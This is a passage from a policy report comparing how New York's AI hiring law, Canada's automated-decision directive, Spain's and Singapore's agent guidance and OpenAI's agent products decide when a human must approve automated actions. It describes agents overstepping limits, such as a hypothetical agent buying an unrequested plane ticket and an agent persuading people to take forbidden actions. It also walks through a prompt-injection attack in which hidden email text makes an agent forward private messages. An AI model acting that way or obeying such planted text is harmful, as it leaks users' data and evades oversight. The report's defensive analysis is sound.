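These numbers may not reflect widespread violations. An employer with no posted audit may be complying with the law, either because it uses no such tool or because it has correctly decided that its tool falls outside the three situations. It might also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding a bad result, and would then be in breach if it was already using a covered tool. Or it might have posted the audit where nobody finds it. Notices are even harder to count, because employers may send them by email and the students did not apply for any jobs.

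From outside, all of these look the same. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell whether a missing document is a breach. The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers used covered tools, which the public doesn't know. If only 14 did, all of them had published an audit, but if 140 did, only 10% had. Finding out would require knowing what software each employer uses and how its recruiters treat the output.

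The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. This is the best available evidence on how employers classify themselves, but it covers only the few that chose to reply, and nobody checked whether the 23 were right.

More time did not solve the problem. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue). They cite an industry report that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. Such software doesn't necessarily score applicants, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many companies broke the law either.

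### The State Comptroller's audit

A public authority has powers that students lack, so it might have been able to tell the two groups apart. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 had been "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

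The DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and few came. When the auditors rang the city's 311 helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. (Their consultancy advises employers on bias audits.)

The DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the quality of the companies' audits and the independence of the people who did them.

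This comparison shows that the DCWP missed faults in documents it reviewed. It provides almost no evidence about the threshold, because all 32 companies had published audits and so had already behaved as if the law applied to them. The sample included no employers that had decided the law did not apply to them.

The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but under this law there would be little such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. The agency accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. Those proposals were the most likely to catch a misclassified tool because, as in Britain, candidates who get no notice have little reason to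 complain.

Sources differ on whether the DCWP could investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to do so, while the Comptroller's auditors found that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that the DCWP rarely used it.

The three-part test has not changed since then, but the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools, reports that the agency has more money and staff, a new research division and the power to issue subpoenas. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech that autumn. With a subpoena, the agency could find out how an employer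 actually uses its scores. But it has also taken on pricing, subscriptions and chatbots, and it is not yet clear how much attention hiring will get.

### Three ways around the test, and the evidence for each

Employers have a clear motive to stay outside the law. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Publishing an audit could cost an employer more, because American regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, and rejected candidates can use such a ratio in court. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits the students found were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then did not publish it.

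An employer that hides a required audit is plainly breaking the law, which is different from gaming the threshold. An employer whose tool falls outside the test has no need to hide anything, and a tool can fall outside it in at least three ways.

The rules cover a tool only if a computer at least partly determines which inputs count and how much. *Navigating the Legal Landscape of AI Hiring Tools*, a guide for employers by the law firm Windels Marx, accordingly says that statistical models designed by people fall outside the law. As with the AI Act's exemption, a vendor could try to avoid the law by presenting a fixed formula as the work of its staff, even if it had copied the weights from a trained model.

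There is good evidence that employers avoid the law by classifying their tools as not covered. Besides the 23 replies, the students found one employer that had posted an audit under a long disclaimer saying that the law didn't cover its tool. There is no documented case of an employer or vendor rebuilding or relabelling a tool to avoid the law. One employer said it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs because of the law, but this isn't gaming, because candidates for those jobs really are treated differently.

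An employer that adds a recruiter to look at each application can say that it no longer relies solely on the score, but that deals with only the first of the three situations. The law still applies if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules the recruiter. Some employers seem to have overlooked this, since the students found statements telling applicants that the company did not rely solely on automated tools, as if that were enough to exempt it.

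So employers do point to human involvement. Nobody knows whether their recruiters have any influence, because nobody has watched them work or published their refusal rates. Critics of California's regulations alleged in a public comment that employers had used this strategy in New York. They were probably right about some employers, but the allegation doesn't establish how common the strategy was.

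An employer could easily lower the stated weight, and could do so without lying. Employers don't have to publish their weights, and neither study contains a case of one changing them.

Suppose an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight and the interview 60%, both on a scale of 100. The scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 80, with a standard deviation of 5. The score then typically moves a candidate's total by 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, and the interview moves it by 0.6 × 5 = 3. If the two are unrelated, the score accounts for 64/(64 + 9), or about 88%, of the variation in the totals. The score therefore largely determines who is hired, even though the interview has the larger official weight.

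### Recording the claim that a rule does not apply

An employer that decides the law doesn't cover its tool doesn't have to tell anyone. The simplest remedy is to make it file a short statement, much as the AI Act requires of providers that consider a listed system exempt. The statement would give the name of the tool, the stage of hiring, the number of candidates and why the employer thinks the law doesn't cover it.

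The DCWP could then check a random sample. If it examined 50 statements and found 10 of them wrong, the share of wrong claims among all those filed would probably lie between 11% and 33%. That would supply much of the missing denominator. Employers that had never heard of the law would still file nothing, and some would file false statements. But an investigator can disprove a false statement and has nothing to disprove when an employer stays silent.

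The statement should include results as well as weights. If only two of 600 candidates with low scores advanced, the 40% weight that the employer's policy gives the score hardly matters.

Wright and colleagues would go further and remove most of employers' discretion. Under their proposal, the law would cover any system that turns candidates' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and employers would file their audits in a common repository. They concede that the present test may encourage employers to rely less on software, and their proposal would end that incentive. Broader coverage still seems worthwhile for an audit requirement, since covering too much only leads to unnecessary audits, but it is less attractive for human approval, where it leads to approval fatigue.

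Firms that run AI agents are in the employers' position when they decide which of their agents' actions need approval. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls in a month, and the software holds 40 of them for a person to approve and logs only those. A manager who reviews the 40 repeats the DCWP's mistake with the 32 companies, because the software had already recognised every call in the sample as important. The other 9,960 may have been harmless or misclassified, and the manager can't tell which from the log.

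The firm therefore needs a record of the calls it let through, including the standing rule that allowed each one and what the call actually did, because a tool named "update_record" may also delete records. Someone who didn't write the rules can then check a random sample. If 100 calls turn up no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 3%, which could still mean almost 300 misclassified calls a month. It makes sense to sample most heavily where a mistake would do more harm, such as emails to clients, and to check only a few of the thousands of calls that open a file.

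## Canada's directive: human decisions required by level of impact

Canada's federal departments must score an automated decision system before they use it, and they must publish the score even if it is low. A New York employer files nothing if it concludes that the hiring law doesn't cover its tool. In Canada, the score also determines whether software may make the final decision or a person must make it.

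Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for the federal government, reviews it every two years. The directive applies to decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether a person may enter Canada or receive a benefit.

A department can't avoid the directive by adding a nominal reviewer. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers partial automation even when an officer makes the final decision. It therefore covers software that only scores applicants or alerts an officer to something unusual. Nobody has to establish how strongly the officer relies on the software, whereas the German courts had to establish how strongly SCHUFA's customers relied on its scores.

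### The four levels

The fourth review of the directive, in 2024 and 2025, revised the descriptions of its four impact levels. The table gives the wording proposed in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) and the score bands from the Secretariat's page on the questionnaire, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026).

| Level | Score | Likely impacts | Final decision |
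|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to none, easily reversible, brief | Software may make it |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | Software may make it |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | A person must make it |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A person must make it |

Before the review, the April 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV. The Secretariat's *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025), which summarises the consultation, lists no change to this rule. According to the 2026 page, human involvement still increases with the level.

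The proposed text gives more detail about what people should do. At levels I and II, they would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At the upper levels, they would also have to review its output for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would have to document overrides. But the text sets no minimum time for a review, so an officer could still approve a recommendation without reading the file.

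The proposal also made the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for approving level I and II systems before they go into use. These levels previously needed no specific approval. Level III systems need approval from the head of the department, and level IV systems from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Secretariat also decided that training at levels III and IV should cover a system's effects on privacy, fairness and human rights.

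### From answers to a level

The questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation in 2024, according to the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). It now has 65 about risk and 41 about mitigation.

The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Data accounts for 55 and impact for 52, followed by the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The impact questions ask how long the effects last, whether they can be reversed, and how they affect things such as rights, health and income. The mitigation questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and ways to challenge a decision.

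The department adds up the risk points to get a raw score. If it has earned at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the raw score. It then divides the result by 169 to get the percentage that determines the level.

Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for a disability benefit. The project scores 90 of a possible 169 risk points, or 53.3%, which puts it at level III, so an officer would have to make each final decision. But the department has earned 62 mitigation points, or 80.5% of the maximum, which qualifies it for the 15% deduction. This lowers the score to 76.5 points, or 45.3%, and moves the project to level II, where the software may refuse applicants on its own.

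With 61 mitigation points, or 79.2%, the department would get no deduction and would still need the officer to make the final decision. One more point would remove that requirement, as it would for any project with the same mitigation score and a raw score between 87 and 99 points. A project that gets the deduction needs more than 149 of the 169 risk points to reach level IV.

The deduction can be defended because better data makes wrong refusals less likely and a quick appeal limits the damage they do. The deduction also gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards they might otherwise skip.

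But the 80% test applies to the total score, so it doesn't matter which safeguards earn the points. Points for privacy measures can help a department remove the officer from the decision, although those measures do nothing for an applicant whom the software wrongly refuses. A department could qualify without consulting anyone, because the other mitigation questions are worth 67 points and it needs only 62. The deduction also gives a department with 61 points a strong incentive to find one more.

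The Secretariat is stricter about the measures that the directive requires at each level, such as peer review, and does not lower a project's level for carrying them out. This is sensible, because a department could otherwise avoid a requirement by meeting it. The deduction comes close to allowing this, since good safeguards can exempt a department from the most important safeguard, a human decision.

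### Reversibility as one item in a sum

A system's total score determines its level, and reversibility is only one of the things that add to it. A system making irreversible decisions may therefore be placed below level IV, even though the descriptions in the table suggest it belongs there.

A project with the maximum score for both impact and type of decision would have 60 points, or 35.5% of the points available, which is only level II. It would need 27 more points from the other four areas to be clearly at level III. A project with no points for impact or type of decision could still reach 109 points, or 64.5%, and need a human decision every time.

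Real projects are unlikely to score at either extreme. Software that makes grave decisions usually uses personal data and often serves vulnerable people, which adds points elsewhere in the score. Still, the calculation shows that low scores for data and technology can offset a serious and permanent effect on the applicant.

Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure it has. For risk questions, however, it rewards departments for not knowing, because a lower score can mean a lower impact level. If the department in the example couldn't answer a few risk questions and lost six points as a result, its raw score would be 84, or 49.7%, which would put it at level II without any deduction.

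Both problems have simple remedies. The questionnaire could score an unknown risk as high, and the directive could require a person to make any decision that the department cannot undo, whatever the total score. The second change would bring some otherwise low-risk systems under the rule, but it would match the directive's description of the levels. The Secretariat has postponed evaluating the scoring until after the fourth review.

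### Departments score themselves

The people responsible for a project usually know it best and have the most to gain from a low score. For example, Employment and Social Development Canada published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning project meant to reduce the work of recalculating Employment Insurance benefits when new information about a claim arrives. A senior economic analyst in the department's benefits branch completed the questionnaire. The document shows points next to the answers, so outsiders can check the arithmetic and question answers that don't fit the project's description, but they can't easily tell whether the answers are true.

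Peer reviewers are better placed to do that. The Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* includes questions on whether the documents support the answers and whether any discrepancy points to a different level. However, according to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, only projects at level II or higher need a peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its project at level I avoids the check that might have exposed the mistake. A reviewer also can't do much about the disability benefit example, where every answer may be accurate but the scoring rule lowers the project by one level.

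The public record has improved. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that departments did not have to publish information about peer reviews and that the deadline for releasing assessments was unclear. The April 2023 version of the directive required departments to publish the assessments and the information about peer reviews before a system went into use.

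It is still hard to tell how complete the record is because, as with New York's audits, a missing assessment isn't necessarily a breach. Readers also can't work out what share of systems reach levels III and IV from the published assessments alone, because a system that a department has failed to assess has no level. Comparisons over time are difficult too, since the scoring method has changed (World Privacy Forum, 2024).

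The fourth review could have helped, because the Secretariat had proposed that departments submit a signed summary of how each system meets the directive and that the Secretariat publish an annual overview. It dropped both ideas after the consultation, in which some respondents said that publishing a summary would not improve compliance. Of the 50 institutions that commented, 29 were federal bodies, many of which would have had to write the summaries. Respondents also asked for an independent oversight body, which the Secretariat left for a later, broader update.

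It is unclear who checks compliance. In its response to the consultation, the Secretariat wrote that Canada's Chief Information Officer has no power to monitor compliance and that this is the job of each department's head. Yet according to the 2026 page, the same officer's staff are responsible for "overseeing departmental compliance". The directive is also weaker than a statute. Mabkhout, in a legal analysis that uses it as an example, writes that such directives lack truly binding legal status. An applicant who learns that a department never assessed the system that refused her is probably in a weaker position than someone relying on Article 22 of the GDPR.

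### Grading a system and grading an action

Reversibility is also a common test for AI agents, in Spain's guidance and in the permission settings of agent products. However, a Canadian department grades a whole system rather than individual actions. It does this before using the system, and again on a schedule or when the system's functions change, but an agent's actions can differ greatly in risk from one minute to the next.

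Suppose an AI agent that handles benefits claims opens a claimant's file, emails her to ask for a missing payslip, corrects her postcode and suspends her payments. Opening the file changes nothing, and anyone can restore the old postcode, but the suspension may make her miss her rent. If the system as a whole is at level II, the agent may carry out all four actions without human involvement.

At level III, an officer would have to decide on the suspension, but the directive still wouldn't require anyone to approve the email, because asking for a payslip doesn't decide anything about the claimant's rights. But if the agent attaches her medical records and sends them to the wrong address, the harm is serious and permanent. Requiring a person to approve outgoing emails could prevent it.

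A system's grade can also become outdated. The directive requires departments to update the assessment when a system's functionality changes, which should include giving an agent a new tool. But a team that adds tools every week is unlikely to answer all 106 questions each time. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission to the fourth review, called for continuous monitoring of advanced AI systems and for safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power.

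*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes checking each of an agent's acts as it happens. Its design would register every agent to a legally responsible person or organisation and use software to test the agent's acts against machine-readable legal rules in force at that moment. This would fit the way agents work, but the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions. The software would also have to interpret terms such as "difficult to reverse" within seconds, whereas a Canadian department can spend weeks on them and have an outside expert read its answer.

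Grading individual actions can also miss patterns across cases. Suppose the benefits agent wrongly proposes suspending 4% of claimants in one region and 8% in another. An officer who approves suspensions one at a time won't see the difference, because no single file shows it. The Canadian questionnaire is better suited to this problem because it includes questions about how well a system performs for different groups of people.

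Harm can also build up from steps that look harmless. The agent might send a claimant three requests for documents, each with a short deadline, while she is in hospital. Someone could withdraw any of these letters, so a rule that requires approval only for irreversible actions wouldn't cover them. When she misses the last deadline, the department's older software closes her claim automatically. Because the agent made no tool call to close it, no one is asked to approve the closure. Canada's questionnaire might not identify this risk either if the department assesses the agent and the older software separately. The Secretariat has postponed work on the cumulative effects of automated systems.

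A department could use both methods. The assessment would determine how much testing and training the agent needs, and standing rules would determine which of its actions need an officer's approval. The rules should not copy Canada's scoring method. If detailed logs and clean data could lower an agent's score, it might be allowed to suspend payments unsupervised, although neither helps a claimant who has already lost her flat. It would be safer to hold every suspension until an officer has read the file, whatever the system's overall score.

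## Spain's guidance on AI agents: four grounds for human approval

Canada's directive gives a whole system one level, so a department can't use it to decide which of an agent's actions need an officer's approval. Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) addressed that question in February 2026. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* applies the GDPR directly to agents and gives four grounds on which an agent should wait for human approval.

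Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* calls the AEPD's 71-page document the current benchmark, because no other European authority had published anything as detailed. It adds that businesses may treat the safeguards as a compliance checklist. The AEPD more modestly describes the text as an introductory study, and warns against piling up measures without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre".

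### Why autonomy alone does not trigger Article 22

An agent can work entirely alone without making a decision that Article 22 covers. In the AEPD's example, a company's agent searches the internet for events, summarises them and sends each employee the ones that match their declared interests. Nobody checks the results, but they don't significantly affect anyone. Covington's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, published on Inside Privacy, reads the AEPD the same way: whether Article 22 applies depends on the decision's effect and on whether a person was meaningfully involved. Article 22 therefore still applies to a simple program that refuses every loan application that scores below a cut-off, even though the program has no autonomy.

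The same instruction can have minor effects on some people and significant effects on others. Freshfields gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reschedule all client meetings affected by a new travel policy. The agent searches calendars and sends messages without anyone making a decision along the way. For most clients, the new date is a minor inconvenience. But if one client is a job-seeker and the employer fills the post before her new date, the agent may have made a significant decision about her.

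Many risky actions involve no decision about a person. The AEPD notes that an agent with access to email or file transfer can expose personal data even where Article 22 does not apply. For example, the consultant's agent in the first section sends a client's figures to the wrong address without deciding anything about the client. For such actions, the AEPD relies on the general duty in Article 24 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to take measures that fit the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The AEPD also wants organisations to plan from the start how they could reverse certain actions.

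This leaves the client in a weaker position than the loan applicant. When a bank relies on the contract exception, the applicant can demand that a person look at her case, but the client has no similar right to insist that someone approve the email. The organisation decides whether to require approval, and the client may learn of that choice only after the figures have leaked.

An agent can disclose data without sending a message. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection* describes each call to an outside service as in effect a partial export of data that users may never see happen. If the consultant's agent searches the web for a client's name together with the words "unpaid tax", the search company receives both. Requiring human approval for emails would not prevent this. The AEPD suggests an approved list of services for each purpose, and checks on what the agent passes to them.

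### The four grounds and who applies them

The AEPD's four grounds and nearly all its examples appear in almost the same words in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published in January 2026. The AEPD lists the framework among its references. Neither authority says who should apply each ground while the agent is running, so the last two columns of the table are this report's interpretation.

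| Ground | The AEPD's examples | Type of rule | Who would usually apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in health care or law, actions that may create legal liability, using stored credentials | Principle | The organisation in advance, or a model case by case |
| Irreversible | Permanently deleting data, sending communications, paying | Principle whose examples work as a list | Software that recognises the tool |
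| Atypical | Using a system outside the agent's work, choosing a delivery route twice the median length | Comparison with normal behaviour | Monitoring software |
| User-defined | Purchases above a certain amount | List | Software, following the user's limit |

High impact is the hardest ground to apply. Almost any email could create legal liability, and software can't identify the ones that will from the tool's name. The organisation has to either list high-impact actions beforehand or have a model classify the agent's actions as they come up. The AEPD adds one example to Singapore's, suggesting that an agent ask for approval before it uses a stored password for a critical step. This is easier to enforce because software can detect when an agent retrieves a stored password. For example, an agent might store the password it used to book train tickets, then retrieve it weeks later when a web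 page requires a login.

The examples of irreversible actions correspond closely to tools, so a developer could turn them into standing rules in an afternoon. But "sending communications", taken literally, covers every message, so an agent that sends 60 emails a day would produce 60 approval prompts, most of them for trivial replies. Singapore's framework, in its section on assessing risk, gives the narrower example of emails to external parties. A rule based on that example would still hold the consultant's email for approval and let most office messages through, but it would also let through a salary list sent to the whole staff.

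A developer can also avoid the prompt by making the action reversible, for example by holding each email for ten minutes before sending it. The delay is a safeguard if someone checks the outbox in that time. But a company could also game the threshold by classifying deletion as reversible because it keeps backups for 30 days, even if a customer doesn't discover the loss until day 40. The AEPD does not say how long an action must remain reversible or who must be able to reverse it.

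Requiring approval for atypical actions can catch ones that nobody thought to list, but it needs a record of what is normal. Suppose a courier's agent plans 400 deliveries a day in a rural area and must ask for approval when a route is more than twice the median length. If 5% of the correct routes are that long, the rule would produce about 20 unnecessary prompts a day. Raising the limit to four times the median would remove most of these prompts, but it would also let some very long detours through without approval. If the software calculates the median from the agent's own recent routes, the limit will also rise as the agent starts choosing longer routes than it should.

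User-defined limits are the simplest to enforce, but they mainly protect the user. Someone who sets a €200 limit on purchases is protecting their own money, and the people whose data the agent handles have no say in it. The AEPD is therefore right to present these limits as an addition to the organisation's own. IMDA's May 2026 revision of the Singapore framework is looser. It includes a case study of a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that also lets users or organisations relax the default permissions for lower-risk projects.

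### The Rule of 2

The four grounds apply to one action at a time, while the Rule of 2 concerns what an agent is able to combine. It began in 2021 as a security rule for browser software, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapted it for agents. In the AEPD's version, an agent should not have all three of these properties at once:

1. It processes information from sources that nobody controls.
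2. It can access sensitive information.
3. It acts automatically, without human supervision.

The rule is a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A language model receives its user's instructions and the text of an incoming email in the same form, and may obey either. An attacker could email the agent an instruction, in white text on a white background, to collect private messages from the inbox and forward them. This attack works only if the agent has all three properties. The first exposes the agent to the attacker's instruction, the second gives it access to the private messages, and the third lets it send them out.

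The AEPD's example is an agent that answers email automatically. It accepts messages from anyone, has unrestricted access to sensitive information on the user's systems, and can send replies, change its own long-term memory or copy data elsewhere without supervision. The AEPD says that organisations should not allow this configuration. They can fix it by removing any one of these three properties. A person could approve each reply before it goes out, the agent could read only messages whose integrity and security the organisation can guarantee (in Meta's version, mail from trusted senders), or the organisation could cut off the agent's access to sensitive information.

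Only the first of these repairs involves an approval gate. Under the rule, designers can use either of the other two to make an agent safer without human approval. If the agent needs all three properties to do its job, approval is the remaining option.

Counting a change to memory as an action closes a gap in Meta's rule, which applies within a single session (a run that starts with no earlier text in front of the model). An attacker could plant an instruction in the agent's memory on Monday, and it could take effect on Tuesday in a session that reads no outside mail. If changing memory counts as an action, an agent that reads outside mail and has sensitive access needs supervision before it stores anything.

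The AEPD also words its guidance too strictly when it says that an agent with the first and third properties must have no access to "sensitive information or personal data". An incoming email usually contains the sender's name and address, which are personal data, so hardly any email agent could comply. A sensible reading is that the agent should see no personal data beyond the message it is answering.

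Meta states that the Rule of 2 does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, as the consultant's email shows. The agent reads only the firm's spreadsheet and address book. It has sensitive access and acts automatically but processes no untrusted input, so it satisfies the rule, yet it still sends the figures to the wrong client. Under the ground for irreversible actions, a person would have had to approve the email before it was sent. The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum, to which data protection law adds requirements such as accurate information and limits on decisions about children, so the four grounds still apply to an agent that satisfies the rule.

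### Who can review an agent's action

The AEPD had published its criteria for reviewers before it turned to agents. The AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a 2024 post about Article 22, illustrates most of them:

- **Competence** means the authority to change the outcome. A prison officer who carries out a parole decision cannot alter the algorithm's prediction of reoffending, so the officer's part in the process does not count.
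- **Training** means being able to judge the decision. An automated diagnosis needs a health professional from the relevant specialty.
- **Independence** means freedom from pressure to agree. An organisation may limit how many decisions a reviewer can dispute, or be reluctant to question a system it has paid for.
- **Diligence** means using the authority in practice, and not deferring to the machine out of habit.
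- **Means** include the information, tools and time to review each decision, and a chance to step in before it takes effect.

The AEPD names sufficient time for review as a separate condition. It gives the example of a reviewer who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which is impossible because it would mean reading 21 pages a minute. California's agency declined to include a requirement of sufficient time in its definition.

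The AEPD also says the reviewer should have more information than Britain's draft calls for, including facts that the system never considered but that she thinks matter to the case. Under the Spanish criteria, the British manager who warned an employee for lateness should also have been able to find out why the employee was late.

For agents, the demands for information and time conflict. IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests because people can't digest long logs. But short requests rely on summaries, and IMDA warns in its revised version that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. The software could partly solve this by copying the recipient, attachment and amount directly from the tool call and showing them beside the summary. The consultant could then compare the address with the client's name in a few seconds. This would not help with a complicated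 computer command, which is one reason IMDA also says in the revised version that reviewers need expertise in the subject.

For automated processes that greatly affect people's rights, the AEPD suggests that organisations consider a second reviewer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, is more precise. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks whether more than one person checks such decisions independently and whether there is a procedure for settling disagreements. Uber's pairs of reviewers may not have worked independently. To keep the second check independent, the software should hide the first reviewer's answer until both have replied.

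The AEPD also notes that, when something goes wrong, organisations are tempted to blame the supervisor instead of the faults that made the incident possible. Ben Green made the same objection to human oversight in government. The AEPD responds that a supervisor's responsibility must have limits and can't replace the organisation's own care in choosing and designing the agent. That settles who is responsible under data protection law, but a manager may still blame the employee who supervised the agent.

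### Singapore's framework and the Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is a report on research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added ten principles for managing the risks of agents, the last of which covers human oversight. They write that people cannot approve every action as chains of actions become longer and more complex. If an agent makes 500 tool calls and a person spends 20 seconds on each, the approvals take almost three hours. The contributors recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity, together with live monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems.

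IMDA agrees that continuous oversight is impractical at scale, and the AEPD also requires approval only for certain actions. The IMDA, AEPD and Consensus documents all contain the same four grounds, but their agreement is limited support for those grounds because the documents are connected. The AEPD's text follows IMDA's, which the Consensus cites, and IMDA staff sat on the Consensus's steering committee and helped coordinate the writing. The agreement shows that the grounds are convenient to adopt, but not that three groups reached them separately or that anyone tested them.

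Bengio and colleagues would relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The AEPD instead ties autonomy to the risk of each use and asks organisations to give evidence for the level of autonomy they choose. It has no scheme for loosening control as an agent builds a good record.

Earned autonomy is attractive because it saves reviewers' attention for the agents that need it. But an agent would need about 3,000 actions in a row without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that it errs less than once in a thousand. The record also depends on how carefully reviewers check. If they approve everything unread, few mistakes come to light, the agent appears reliable, and the organisation stops requiring approval because reviewers missed its mistakes. Planted errors, which the EDPS recommends for keeping reviewers alert,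 would reveal that reviewers weren't reading. A good record is also weak evidence of how an agent would behave under attack. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers at Google DeepMind who expect attackers to deliberately wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

IMDA's revised version adds a rule that the AEPD's four grounds lack. An organisation can deny an action by default when no reviewer is available, or when an agent tries something new that no approval policy covers. This addresses the main weakness of a list, which is that it can miss actions nobody foresaw. Denial by default would have stopped the consultant's agent from sharing the client's figures through a public link, because no policy covered that action. The drawback is that the agent must stop at each new tool until someone writes a rule for it, and people in a hurry may write very broad rules.

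None of the three documents says how large a payment must be to count as high impact, how many approvals one person can handle in an hour or how long a good record must be. IMDA's revised version suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, because few refusals and fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. The EDPS warns that a system that often needs human intervention is not ready for use. A refusal rate can therefore be too low or too high, but neither authority gives a threshold for either. As in the refund example, the thresholds depend on how often the agent is wrong.

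A single official limit on approvals per hour would make little sense, since a person can check the address on an email much faster than the grounds for suspending someone's benefits. But authorities could require each organisation to set and record its own limits in advance. If a company had set a limit of 40 approvals an hour per reviewer, and its logs showed that a reviewer had handled 300, an inspector would not have to argue about what "sufficient time" means.

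## How agent products decide when to ask

Neither Spain's nor Singapore's guidance sets a numerical threshold for when an agent must ask for approval. Developers still have to decide, because their software must run each tool call, refuse it or hold it until a person answers. Some developers write fixed rules for this, while others leave most of the choice to the model that proposed the action.

### What OpenAI proposed in 2023

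In 2023, OpenAI published early guidance on agents, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

One proposal is that a user should approve any decision that is too important to get wrong even occasionally, such as a large payment that nobody can reverse. Agents should be unable to take some actions, such as controlling weapons. For less important actions, a log that people review afterwards might be enough, provided the actions are easier to undo.

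Shavit and colleagues also described two ways approval could fail. A user who has to approve many decisions must make each one quickly, and an agent that can't take a forbidden action may email someone and persuade them to take it. They left open how an agent's reliability should affect which actions need approval, whether some actions, such as forming a contract, always need it, and whether a minimum review time would stop people from approving without reading. They also asked how developers could test whether an agent keeps to its limits, and OpenAI now publishes results of such tests.

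### OpenAI and Google: a model decides when to ask

OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator refused some high-risk tasks and asked for confirmation before critical actions, according to the *Operator System Card*. OpenAI kept this approach in ChatGPT agent, which could also run code and open a user's online files. It trained the model to ask before finalising actions that affect "the state of the world", such as completing a purchase or sending an email (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). The model itself has to apply this general principle.

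OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent not to gamble, buy regulated goods or transfer money between accounts, even if the user asks. It also trained the agent to refuse high-stakes decisions about housing, jobs or credit that rely on highly sensitive personal data. A landlord's agent should therefore refuse to reject tenants because of their medical records, but this rule would not stop it from rejecting them because of their income.

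One control in ChatGPT agent doesn't depend on the model's judgement. When the agent is logged into a sensitive account, such as email or banking, the software pauses it if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

In OpenAI's test, the agent asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, about the same as Operator. OpenAI says the true rate is higher because the test wrongly counted many correct cases as failures. Among the actions OpenAI considers critical, the agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes (such as changing who can open a shared document) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

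If the true rate were 91% and failures were independent, an agent that carried out ten relevant actions would have about a 61% chance of skipping at least one question. At 99.9%, the chance would be about 1%. Which messages count as high-stakes therefore matters a great deal. The consultant's email with a client's figures might well qualify, but the model has to recognise that from the contents.

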